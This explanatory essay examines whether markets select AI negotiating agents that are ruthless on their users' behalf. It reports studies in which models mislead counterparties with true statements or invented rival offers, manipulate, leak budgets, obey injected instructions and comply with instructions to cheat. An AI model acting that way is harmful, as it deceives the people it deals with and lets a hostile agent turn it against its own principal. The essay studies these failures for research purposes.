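# Do markets select for AI agents that are selfish on their users' behalf?

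## What does it mean for an AI agent to be selfish on someone else's behalf?

AI agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that carry out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision. Some of those tasks now require the agent to deal with another party that has its own interests. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) list products that companies already ship, including a Pine AI agent that disputes bills by phone and Google's "Ask for Me," which calls small businesses to ask about prices. Li works for Pine AI. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees.

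People and firms will keep some AI agents and drop others, and developers will copy the ones that perform well or train them further. The worry is that this selection favours agents that push their own side's interests and disregard everyone else's. Whether selection favours selfish agents depends partly on what "selfish" means, since an agent that bargains hard for its user may keep nothing for itself.

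Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 for a second-hand bicycle, and a buyer will pay up to $100. Each leaves the haggling to an agent, and neither agent knows the other side's limit. The buyer's agent opens at $45, the seller's agent asks for $95, and after a few more rounds they settle at $70.

The buyer's agent acts on behalf of the buyer, who is its *principal*. The seller is the *counterparty*, and so is her agent. A *bystander* is anyone else whom the deal affects, such as the pedestrian the buyer may hit if the brakes are bad and nobody has mentioned it. The two limits, $40 and $100, are *reservation prices*, the worst prices each side would accept before walking away. The $60 gap between them is the *surplus*. Any price inside the gap leaves both people better off than no deal, and the price determines how they split the $60. At $70 each side gains $30, while at $45 the buyer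 gains $55 and the seller $5. If the agents stick at $45 and $95 until one of them leaves, the result is an *impasse*, and nobody gets any of the $60. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) calculates gains the same way for simulated haggles over rice and soap, with a payoff of zero for both sides when there is no deal.

Lawyers have long worked with these roles. Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and whoever gives it its objective, while the law of agency also considers the third party with whom the agent deals. The instruction "be helpful" seems complete when there are only two parties, but adding a third raises the question of whom the agent should help.

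### Three weights

A simple formula makes the possible answers precise. Write the agent's aim as

V = s × (own payoff) + p × (principal's payoff) + k × (counterparty's payoff)

and suppose that the agent picks whatever makes V largest on average. For the buyer's agent, the principal's payoff is $100 minus the price, and the counterparty's payoff is the price minus $40.

Psychologists have long used a version with two weights, one on a person's own payoff and one on the other person's, called social value orientation. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) builds the same linear form into learning agents. A delegate needs a third weight because it can work for somebody who is neither itself nor the other side. The weights can also vary independently. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) contrasts this with a "tied" version, in which the two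 weights must sum to one, so more concern for the other person means less for oneself. Untied weights can describe an agent that gives much weight to both buyer and seller, or one that gives hardly any to either.

Now suppose the seller's agent has offered to close at $70. The buyer's agent can accept, or it can insist on $45 and risk an impasse. How likely must success be before it insists?

| Agent acting for the buyer | s | p | k | Insists on $45 if the chance of success is above |
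|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 29% |
| Loyal to the principal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| Broadly prosocial | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 78% |
| Equal weight on both sides | 0 | 1 | 1 | never |
| Selfish in itself, with a $10 fee per sale | 1 | 0 | 0 | never |

The loyal agent compares a certain $30 for the buyer with a chance of $55, so it breaks even when that chance is about 55% (30/55). *Principal loyalty* means putting a high weight, p, on the principal and little or none on anyone else. In a haggle, every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller, so the loyal agent is *selfish by proxy*, which means it pursues the principal's gain at another's expense and has no stake of its own. When the buyer and seller want the same thing, such as a pick-up time that suits both, the same agent harms nobody.

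*Broad prosociality* means giving real weight to counterparties and bystanders as well as to the principal (the formula needs a fourth term for bystanders). The broadly prosocial agent in the table still prefers a lower price to a higher one, as does any agent whose k is smaller than its p. Its concern for the seller affects how much risk of an impasse it will accept to get the lower price. If k equals p, the agent is indifferent to the price and would let the buyer pay $99. If k is greater than p, it prefers a higher price and is in effect working for the seller.

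Selfishness by proxy is also different from spite. A spiteful, or competitive, agent has a negative k and will give up some of the principal's money to leave the seller worse off. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes a standard test that can measure the difference. The subject makes six choices among ways to divide resources with another person, and the average division is converted to an angle. The subject counts as competitive below −12.04°, individualist from there to 22.45°, cooperative up to 57.15°, and altruistic beyond that.

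The formula does not favour the even split at $70 unless one adds a term for inequality between the payoffs, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

An agent that is *selfish in itself* pursues its own ends even at the principal's expense. A buyer's agent that cares only about earning a $10 fee for each completed sale would choose a certain deal at $95 over an 80% chance of one at $60, because a certain $10 beats an 80% chance of $10. The buyer would then gain $5 instead of an expected $32. The agent that weighs both sides equally would make the same choice, because the price doesn't matter to it here, only whether the sale goes through. The buyer therefore could not tell from this one deal whether the agent was too kind to the seller or was seeking a fee. The two agents would act differently if the bicycle were worth only $30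 to the buyer. The fee-seeker would still close the sale, while the other agent would leave because the trade loses $10 overall.

### What a model could gain for itself

A friend who buys a bicycle for you might pocket ten dollars. It is less obvious what a language model could pocket.

An AI agent can be disloyal to its user without being selfish. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with that seller. A human agent who bought 100 widgets for $9,000, billed the principal $10,000 and kept the difference would breach the same duty of loyalty. But the AI agent keeps nothing. The commission goes to the company, so it is more exact to say the agent has a second principal whom the user does not know about. In another of their examples, the agent passes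 over the cheaper seller because the more expensive one has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent's developer trained into it. Nobody on the agent's side profits in that case, and the user's extra money serves a concern for bystanders.

A training score is a better candidate for something of the model's own. In reinforcement learning, developers score each of the model's attempts and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the trained agent's share of the surplus as the score. By this measure, the buyer's agent would score 0.75 for a bicycle at $55, since the buyer gains $45 of the $60 surplus, and zero for no deal. The score and the principal's gain rise and fall together, so a record of deals can't show whether the agent is pursuing p or s. They diverge only where the agent can raise the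 score without getting a better deal, for example by reporting a price of $45 when the buyer paid $55.

Continued use is a third possibility. An agent that steered the buyer into relying on it, whether or not that helped him, would be serving its own continuation or its maker's revenue. In its document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic says that Claude should not foster reliance on itself that is not in the person's genuine interest.

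None of this requires a model to want anything. The weights summarise what an agent does across many choices, and researchers can estimate them from its behaviour, as an economist estimates a shopper's tastes from receipts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise ask readers to take words such as "lying" and "believing" as metaphors.

A bad deal also doesn't always show how much weight an agent gives the other side's interests. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) observes that an agent can create value, transfer it to the counterparty, or destroy it through delay or by accepting terms that leave its own side worse off. Some of these losses are mistakes. In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have lost it money, although it knew its own value or cost. All 13 attempts came in negotiations where the agents had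 incomplete rather than full information. Confusion seems a likelier explanation than generosity.

### From a low offer to an attack

The weights don't determine how an agent gets the lower price. One can rank its methods by how they affect the other side's ability to decide for itself.

A hard opening offer does the least harm to the other side. An offer of $45 doesn't mislead the seller's agent about the bicycle, and the agent can refuse it. The risk is mostly to the principal, who may end up with nothing. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested a rule-based agent that never conceded, and the counterparty walked away in 97% of scenarios. The counterparty was a script with a fixed rule for leaving after repeated hopeless proposals, so the result shows that refusing to concede can lose deals, but not how often people would walk away.

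A loyal agent has little choice but to keep quiet about its user's limit, so that the seller doesn't learn that the buyer would go to $100. Liu's most careful rule-based agent secured on average 70% of the surplus open to it, but the share fell to zero when Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit. This also follows from the other side's script, which offers exactly the limit once it is disclosed, and Liu notes that present language models are often less quick to exploit such a slip. Across 17 open-weight models, the share of episodes in which the agent disclosed the limit ranged from 2% to 80%. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) blames the usual training goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which do not cover the case. If a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price, a frank answer is honest and helpful, but it costs the buyer money. The paper also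 reports that GPT-5.5 gave away a user's budget while negotiating a rental.

Next comes the misleading truth. The buyer's agent mentions that a bicycle of this make sold last week for $50, and leaves out that it had no wheels. Miceli-Barone and colleagues separate these cases on a scale of honesty:

- 0 for an outright lie
- 1 for a statement that is true but misleading
- 2 for withholding information without lying
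- 3 for openness while still pursuing one's own interest
- 4 for full helpfulness even against one's own interest

They ran five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. When one side knew both reservation prices and the other did not, the better-informed agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, mostly misleading truths and strategic silence rather than flat lies. (The judge was GPT-5.2, itself one of the five, so the exact scores deserve some caution.)

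A lie states something false, such as a rival offer that does not exist. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found some older OpenAI models inventing such offers, and *Who Should Know What?* includes a false claim about cost from a negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Lying seems to be less common than manipulation. *MAGPIE* (2025) recorded manipulation, a broad category that includes "deceptive or indirect means", in 87.8% of cases for GPT-4 and 18% for GPT-5 when the instructions were only implicit, and found lying less often.

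Unlike the tactics below it, silence about the buyer's limit can't leave a seller worse off than no sale, provided she knows what her bicycle is worth to her. It can only reduce her gain. But if the buyer's agent falsely persuades her that the frame is cracked, she may sell the bicycle for $30 and be worse off than if she had never replied.

A buyer's agent can go further still by attacking the seller's agent. It hides an instruction in its message telling the seller's agent to accept $10, and the seller's agent obeys. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The seller's agent has stopped working for her, though nobody has deceived her and she may not even be watching. The models in Liu's tests followed injected instructions in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained one.

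Anthropic's guidance sets nearly the same limit. Claude should be "honest and considerate" to the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. On most readings, this allows Claude to make a low offer or stay silent, but not to mislead with true statements. In the test by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, however, the two Claude models scored lowest on honesty of the five models when they had better information than the other party.

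Hard bargaining and deception are therefore separate traits, because hard bargaining concerns an agent's offers and concessions, while deception concerns its claims. Liu's benchmark separates them by design. A scripted counterparty can invent a deadline or a legal cap while conceding at exactly the same pace as a cooperative one. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found agents that were dishonest but bargained softly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, selling with full knowledge of both sides' limits, misled the buyer but got only 29% of the surplus because it conceded towards the buyer's low opening offers. An agent can also bargain hard and honestly, by repeating "my offer is $50" without claiming anything else. So a market might reward hard bargaining and punish deception, for instance where the other side can check an agent's claims.

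Whether markets select for selfishness by proxy depends on three separate questions: what wins deals, what training for deals produces, and what people choose. An agent with a low k gets a better price when the other side gives in and nothing when the other side leaves, and only experiments can show how often each happens. *EvoEmo* (2025), which evolved seller agents for a payoff such as the final sale price, reports that this favoured whatever raised the payoff, including psychological pressure and mild deception. The buyer sees the $70 he paid but not the $55 price that another agent might have got him, and he may also care how his agent treated the seller.

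## How do markets choose between agents, and do people choose ruthless ones?

Selection can favour ruthless agents without anyone planning it. Suppose a thousand people sell second-hand bicycles through AI agents. Some of the agents are ruthless, meaning that they give the buyer's interests no weight and use whatever tactics are profitable, and the rest are broadly prosocial. Each month the sellers compare prices, and some who did badly switch to an agent that did well, so the successful kind becomes more common. The same happens if one company runs all thousand agents and replaces their instructions each month with whichever version earned most.

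A trait such as ruthlessness spreads in this way only if it raises a payoff that somebody measures, the people choosing between agents can see the difference, and what they copy includes the trait. Each of these conditions can fail. For example, an agent may get higher prices by wearing buyers down over forty messages, but if sellers rank agents by how fast they close a sale, that habit counts against it. Or the sellers may notice the higher prices and copy the agent's opening offers, when its persistence earned the money.

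### Who chooses, and what they can see

Households choose between finished products. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) calls the demand for agents "derived demand", because people want an agent for its results and not for the experience of watching it compile price lists for gas grills. People will use an agent if it decides better than they would, or if it decides about as well (perhaps even a little worse) for far less effort. They will want it to be capable, to know their preferences and to be faithful to them, just as they would with a human agent. None of these attributes concerns the person on the other side of the deal.

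It is harder for a household to find out which agent has them, because a family buys a home perhaps once a decade and can't try two agents on the same purchase. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to rely on word of mouth as well as benchmarks, because people will worry that developers have tuned their agents to the benchmarks. They also expect people to have their current agents interview and test new ones. Households would then select for whatever the test measures. A benchmark that scores only the price would favour different agents from one that also penalises lying.

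A firm sees much more. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A firm in that position can run two sets of instructions side by side and keep the one that works better. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) did something similar through a competition. People wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, and the organisers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents.

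Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the deal an agent gets. In the experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each agent's prompt included a figure for its patience, meaning how little it loses by waiting another round. Among the factors the experimenters varied, these figures accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides split the surplus. A firm can write any figure into its agent's prompt, regardless of how much it really loses by waiting. The best figure depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a firm would probably have to find it by trial and error.

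Training a model on the value of its deals, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did, automates the same steps. The scores show which attempt earned more, and training can reinforce anything the model did in a high-scoring attempt, including lying. Selection on deal value should therefore be strongest in training, weaker in firms and weakest in households.

### How far a small edge goes

Suppose an agent's payoff is the average fraction of the surplus it wins, and each kind of agent's market share grows in proportion to its payoff. If ruthless agents earn 0.52 and broadly prosocial ones earn 0.50, the difference on a bicycle with $60 of surplus is $1.20.

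If ruthless agents hold a share r of the market, their share in the next round is

0.52r / (0.52r + 0.50(1 − r))

The ratio of ruthless to prosocial agents grows by a factor of 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, each round. If the two kinds start with equal shares, the ratio after 20 rounds is 1.04²⁰, about 2.19, and ruthless agents hold about 69% of the market.

If two models treat others the same way but one is more capable and earns 0.62 against the other's 0.50, the ratio of their shares grows by a factor of 1.24 each round. The more capable model reaches a share of about 75% after only five rounds.

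| Agents compared, starting level | Payoffs | Share of the first kind after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless against broadly prosocial, same model | 0.52 and 0.50 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| Stronger model against weaker, same manners | 0.62 and 0.50 | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| Stronger and prosocial against weaker and ruthless | 0.62 and 0.52 | 71% | 85% | 97% |

In the last row, ruthlessness still raises the weaker model's earnings, from 0.50 to 0.52. The prosocial agents take over anyway because the stronger model happens to be prosocial. If its developer had made it ruthless, ruthlessness would have spread just as fast, and an observer might well have concluded that the market rewards ruthlessness. Selection for capability can spread whatever disposition the strongest model happens to have, much as a gene can become common because it sits next to a useful one, which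 biologists call hitchhiking.

This seems likely to matter for general-purpose models, which people mostly buy for work other than negotiating. A firm that picks a model because it writes good code also gets its haggling style, and those styles differ. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from three companies, with the same basic prompt. When copies of one model bargained with each other, the buyer took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The order stayed the same when the agents could exchange only numbers.

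In the same experiments, stronger models earned more than weaker ones from the same company, but this pattern did not hold across companies. When a stronger and a weaker model from the same company swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the split of the surplus shifted by roughly 17 percentage points. Replacing only the buyer could matter much less. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5-mini buyer took 35.2%. When selling to other companies' models, Qwen's most capable model kept only 27%, while Google's kept 48%. A firm that chose a model purely on its share of the surplus would therefore not always choose the most capable one.

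Capability had a clearer effect on costly mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the top group. A purchasing department would notice these losses much sooner than a slightly worse price, so selection for capability is probably strongest at the bottom of the range.

The example also keeps payoffs fixed, but they will change in real markets. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people have bought. Suppose that when a ruthless agent meets a prosocial one, the ruthless agent gets 0.60 and the prosocial one gets 0.40. Two prosocial agents get 0.50 each, and two ruthless agents fail to agree 30% of the time, so they average 0.35 each. Ruthless agents do well while they are rare, but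 they meet each other more often as their share of the market grows. Their advantage disappears once that share reaches two-thirds. Both kinds then earn about 0.43, less than the 0.50 every agent earned when all of them were prosocial.

### Can people tell which agent did better?

A small advantage is hard to detect because individual deals vary so much. If the share of the surplus an agent wins has a standard deviation of 0.25 across deals, someone comparing two agents would need about 1,250 deals with each before a gap of 0.02 between their average shares reached twice its standard error. A gap of 0.12 would take about 35 deals with each. A firm with thousands of suppliers could detect even the smaller gap, but a person selling a bicycle would have too few deals to detect either.

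People are bad at comparing even agents built to serve them personally. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), subjects delegated their choices to one of two AI agents, one that worked from their written instructions and one that worked from data on choices they had made. Among subjects whose two agents differed in accuracy, 56% delegated to the one that matched their preferences better, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.133). 82% delegated to the agent they *expected* to do at least as well as the other, so they were trying to choose on performance but often misjudged it.

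If 12% of users always knew which agent was better and the other 88% chose at random, users would pick the better agent 56% of the time. If, similarly, only 12% of the growth in the bicycle market followed payoffs, ruthless agents would go from 50% to about 52% of the market after 20 rounds, instead of to 69%. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the employees whose agents ran on a weaker model also did not notice their disadvantage.

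Users also care about things other than payoff. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different people, and took turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two could accept or decline. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

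- an Advisor suggested a move, and the player decided whether to make it
- a Coach commented on the move that the player had in mind
- a Delegate moved on the player's behalf

On each turn, players could also ignore the AI and act alone.

Of the participants, 44% liked the Advisor best and only 19% preferred the Delegate. Yet the Delegate was the only kind of help that significantly raised the group's total surplus. The model's proposals created more joint surplus than the players' own in every condition, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed, overrode or ignored them. There was weaker evidence that individual users gained from delegating, which Zhu and colleagues call suggestive.

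If developers built whatever these participants preferred, they would build the Advisor, even though it was less profitable. The Delegate was not ruthless, since it made offers that other players wanted to accept, and players acting without help gained 21.6% more surplus when a Delegate was in the game. The experiment does not show whether people would have preferred a greedier Delegate, because all three kinds of help used the same model and differed only in how much control they left to the player.

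*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, also found that many people wanted to keep the final say while the agent did most of the work. People were keener to automate a task when they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. The answers concern imagined situations, but they suggest that financial savings matter, alongside several things unrelated to how much an agent earns.

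When a user reviews every offer, the outcome is also weaker evidence of how the agent itself negotiates, because the user may soften a harsh proposal or toughen a mild one before the other side sees it.

### What gets copied

A person who downloads the agent that got her neighbour a good price may not get the same results, because the agent's success may have depended partly on the neighbour's instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) measured how much an agent's results depend on its instructions. They set up a market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and compared the results with negotiations between humans in the same setting. According to notes on a talk about the paper, the agents bargained over cars.

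Outcomes varied at least as much between agents running the same software as they did between humans. Imas and colleagues then matched the agents with different counterparties, which separates an agent's own effect from the chance effect of its pairing. Who had written the instructions mattered as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped predict the results, although the agents had no access to either.

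But a hard-nosed person may not get a hard-nosed agent. Some of the relationships ran in the opposite direction from those in human negotiations. People also differed in what the researchers call "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue what one wants. According to the talk notes, the worse prompts set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, while the better ones gave rich instructions. A ruthless user who writes only "don't go above $9,000" may therefore get an agent that bargains as its developer trained it to, while a fluent one can pass on more of her own approach.

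The effect of selection depends on whether users copy the model or the prompt. A firm that copies its best-performing prompt into every branch office also copies any ruthlessness in it. Households that switch to a popular app copy the model but add their own instructions, which reintroduces much of the variation. Ruthless behavior should therefore spread more faithfully among firms than among households, unless it is already in the model.

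### Hiring someone to be selfish for you

One reason to pick a ruthless agent is the payoff. A person may also want to profit from conduct that she would be uncomfortable carrying out herself.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, studied human agents in three laboratory experiments based on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another, who has no say. In some treatments, the person with the money decided alone. In others, she could hire an agent to decide for her, and could change agents over repeated rounds. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

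According to the summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, the employers tended to pick the agents who gave away the least. All the conditions for selection were present, since an employer earned more when her agent gave away less, she could respond to what an agent had done, and an agent she rehired behaved the same way. She never had to decide on any amount herself.

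Delegation does not always have this effect. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let people choose whether to make the decision themselves or hand it to an agent. Those who made it themselves gave less than the agents did, perhaps because the most selfish people saw no need for an agent. In the collective-risk experiment, where a group has to contribute enough to prevent a shared loss, delegating to artificial agents made behaviour more prosocial. Contributing in that experiment also helps protect the agent's own principal, unlike giving money away in a dictator game.

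The most detailed work on AI agents is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), a set of 13 experiments. Most of them used a task in which a participant sees the result of a die roll and reports it for money, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. The participant does this ten times, so reporting a six every time pays 60 cents.

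In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left it to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules, saying which number to report for each roll. Others chose an example dataset for the machine to learn from. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study with 801 people made delegation optional and found nearly the same rates of honesty:

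| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose an example dataset | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when the die shows two", and Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes people feel less bad about cheating. "Get me the best price you can" similarly leaves the agent to decide whether to mislead the seller and lets the user avoid thinking about it.

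However, the vague interfaces didn't attract more users. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when they could use the dataset or the dial, but about half delegated with every interface. The results were also less dramatic when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with today's agents. About a quarter of those instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines for significantly more of it than they asked of humans. When the task was declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they did ask machines for slightly more cheating, wanting machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income on average and human agents 85.0%.

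The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Machine agents complied with about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. But a human agent who refuses to cheat is a check on the principal, and replacing that person with a machine that obeys removes the check, even if the principal is no worse than before.

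A supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues comes closest to a market. People chose an agent by looking at agents' past die-roll reports instead of giving instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This is direct evidence that people who can see agents' track records will choose dishonest ones when dishonesty pays.

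This experiment is still quite different from a market for negotiators. The agents' records showed the cheating and the profit together, so we can't tell from people's choices whether they liked the dishonesty or merely put up with it for the money. In the die-roll task, nobody on the other side could catch the lie, walk away or refuse to deal again. The people who would use such agents also may not be typical. After trying both kinds of delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, and this preference was strongest among those who had been honest. If honest people hold back, those who do delegate will be less honest on average than the population. Earlier work by Cohn and colleagues, described in the collective-risk paper, is consistent with this. It found that people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a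 human, and that dishonest people preferred the machine.

No published experiment yet seems to have tested directly whether people choose ruthless agents, by letting them choose repeatedly between a ruthless and a prosocial negotiating agent after seeing what each earned and how it treated the other side. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses research on delegation to AI and calls for more work on the evolutionary dynamics of delegation. For now, the case that people choose ruthless negotiators rests on experiments with dictator games and die rolls.

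### What happens if people do choose prosocial agents

Some people would presumably choose an agent with scruples, but that demand may not last. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems without strong moral constraints have a competitive advantage, because they can behave well when it is useful and still take other profitable opportunities. Ao and Wu (2026) reply in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that a constraint can also benefit the user, since other people will trust an agent that cannot cheat them. In their theoretical model, the constrained agents still eventually lose their market.

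The model is a prisoner's dilemma between strangers. Some numbers, chosen here for illustration, show how it works. If both people cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, that person earns 5 and the other 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. "Conditional cooperators" get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation, which we can set at 4, so they prefer to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. Nobody can see which type a stranger is. With these numbers, a conditional cooperator needs to believe that the chance of cooperation from the other side is at least one in three:

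(1 − 0) / (3 + 4 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/3

Let a quarter of the population be conditional cooperators. That is too few, so everybody defects and earns 1.

Now each person can choose between a "moral" AI agent that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one that can cooperate or defect, and the other side can see which they chose. Conditional cooperators who meet a moral agent know they can safely cooperate. In equilibrium, half of the conditional cooperators adopt a moral agent. Counting the satisfaction, their average payoff rises from 1 to 1.75, so the moral AI has helped them by their own standards.

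Conditional cooperators now earn less money than selfish people. Those with a moral agent earn 0.75 on average, because three-quarters of the people they meet are selfish and exploit them. Those who kept an unconstrained agent earn 1.25, so conditional cooperators as a whole average 1.00. Selfish people earn 1.50, since they now have somebody to exploit. If types that earn more become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls. Once it reaches one in seven, about 14%, a moral agent is no longer worth having even for them, and the market for moral agents disappears.

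The step from earnings to human character is the weakest part of the argument. People change their moral preferences more slowly than they change apps, and income is only one influence on what they value. The step is easier to accept for firms, because a firm that earns more can expand, while one that is regularly exploited may close. The assumption that people will exploit a cooperative machine has some support. The collective-risk paper cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which humans tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present and could often exploit them.

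Ao and Wu also vary how visible the agents are and how reliably the moral agent's safeguard works. If people can only sometimes see which agent the other side is using, the moral agent benefits its user less, people stop adopting it sooner, and more conditional cooperators may remain. A safeguard that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. Others still trust its user, who occasionally gets the chance to defect, so people keep adopting the moral agent for longer and the conditional cooperators decline further.

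If people can refuse to deal after seeing the other side's agent, one possible equilibrium is that everyone, including selfish people, uses a moral agent and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then earn the same, so the pressure against conditional cooperators disappears. But the model also has equilibria in which selfish people still earn more.

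## When does sending a tougher agent pay?

In Ao and Wu's theory, a moral agent helps its user because strangers can see the agent and treat her differently as a result. A tough agent can help in the same way, because people who know it won't concede may concede themselves. Choosing an agent for this effect on others is called *strategic delegation*. The principal appoints an agent whose aims differ from her own and profits from how others respond to those aims.

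So even a principal who wishes no one harm and haggles as well as any software can have a reason to send a ruthless agent in some markets, but in others she would do better with an agent softer than herself.

### Tying one's own hands

The logic goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." When any price in a range would leave both sides better off, each side would rather give way than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so a side that can no longer give way has the advantage.

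His example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. A seller who has seen the bet can take $16,000 or nothing. The bet really changes the buyer's incentives, so he hasn't deceived anyone.

Schelling describes two ways an agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, as when a board authorises an employee to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Or the principal can use an agent that has its own reasons to be firm. A motorist who threatens to sue after an accident may be bluffing, but his insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

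The buyer of the $100 bicycle could commit his AI agent to a tough position by writing a $45 limit into the prompt, or by picking a model whose developer has trained it to concede little. The prompt is the weaker commitment, because he can rewrite it in seconds. A seller who suspects the limit is a bluff can message the buyer and ask him to raise it. Schelling saw the same weakness in the bet, since the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. A trained disposition is harder to undo, at least for a user who has no access to the training.

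Both sides can also commit at the same time. If the seller fixes her agent's floor at $95 before she learns of the buyer's lower ceiling, neither agent can move, so they can't make a deal.

### Two rivals and a bonus

In 1985 the economist John Vickers applied strategic delegation to competing firms. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, then asked why an owner who cares only about profit would reward a manager for anything else. In their main case, each firm decides on its own how much of the same product to make, and the price falls as total output rises.

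A small version shows the mechanism. Two firms have the same unit cost, and the price minus that cost is 30 minus their total output. Each owner leaves the decision to an agent, and she can tell it to act as if every unit sold earned an extra t dollars. The first agent then chooses its output q₁ to maximise

q₁ × (30 + t₁ − q₁ − q₂)

where q₂ is the rival's output. The best choice is

q₁ = (30 + t₁ − q₂) / 2

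The rival's agent reasons in the same way. Solving the two conditions together gives

q₁ = (30 + 2t₁ − t₂) / 3

Without a bonus, each firm makes 10 units, the price is $10 above cost and each owner earns $100. Now the first owner sets her bonus at 6. Her agent expands to 14 units. The rival's agent knows about the bonus, expects the extra output and cuts back to 8, because each unit now brings in less. The price is $8 above cost, so the first owner earns $112 and the rival $64. These figures don't deduct the bonus, which here is only an aim written into the agent's instructions. (With a human manager, the owner can lower the fixed salary to offset it.)

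| First owner's choice | Rival uses no bonus | Rival uses a bonus of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 100 and 100 | 64 and 112 |
| Bonus of 6 | 112 and 64 | 72 and 72 |

The first number in each cell is the first owner's profit. The bonus raises it from 100 to 112 if the rival doesn't use one, and from 64 to 72 if the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both use the bonus and earn 72 each, although they would each earn 100 without it. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma even though their agents follow instructions perfectly.

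When both owners set a bonus of 6, neither would gain by changing theirs. In Fershtman and Judd's model, managers maximise a mixture of profit and sales revenue. This has the same effect as a bonus, because a weight on revenue makes a manager treat each unit as cheaper than it is. If a unit costs $20, a bonus of $6 is equivalent to a 70% weight on profit and a 30% weight on revenue.

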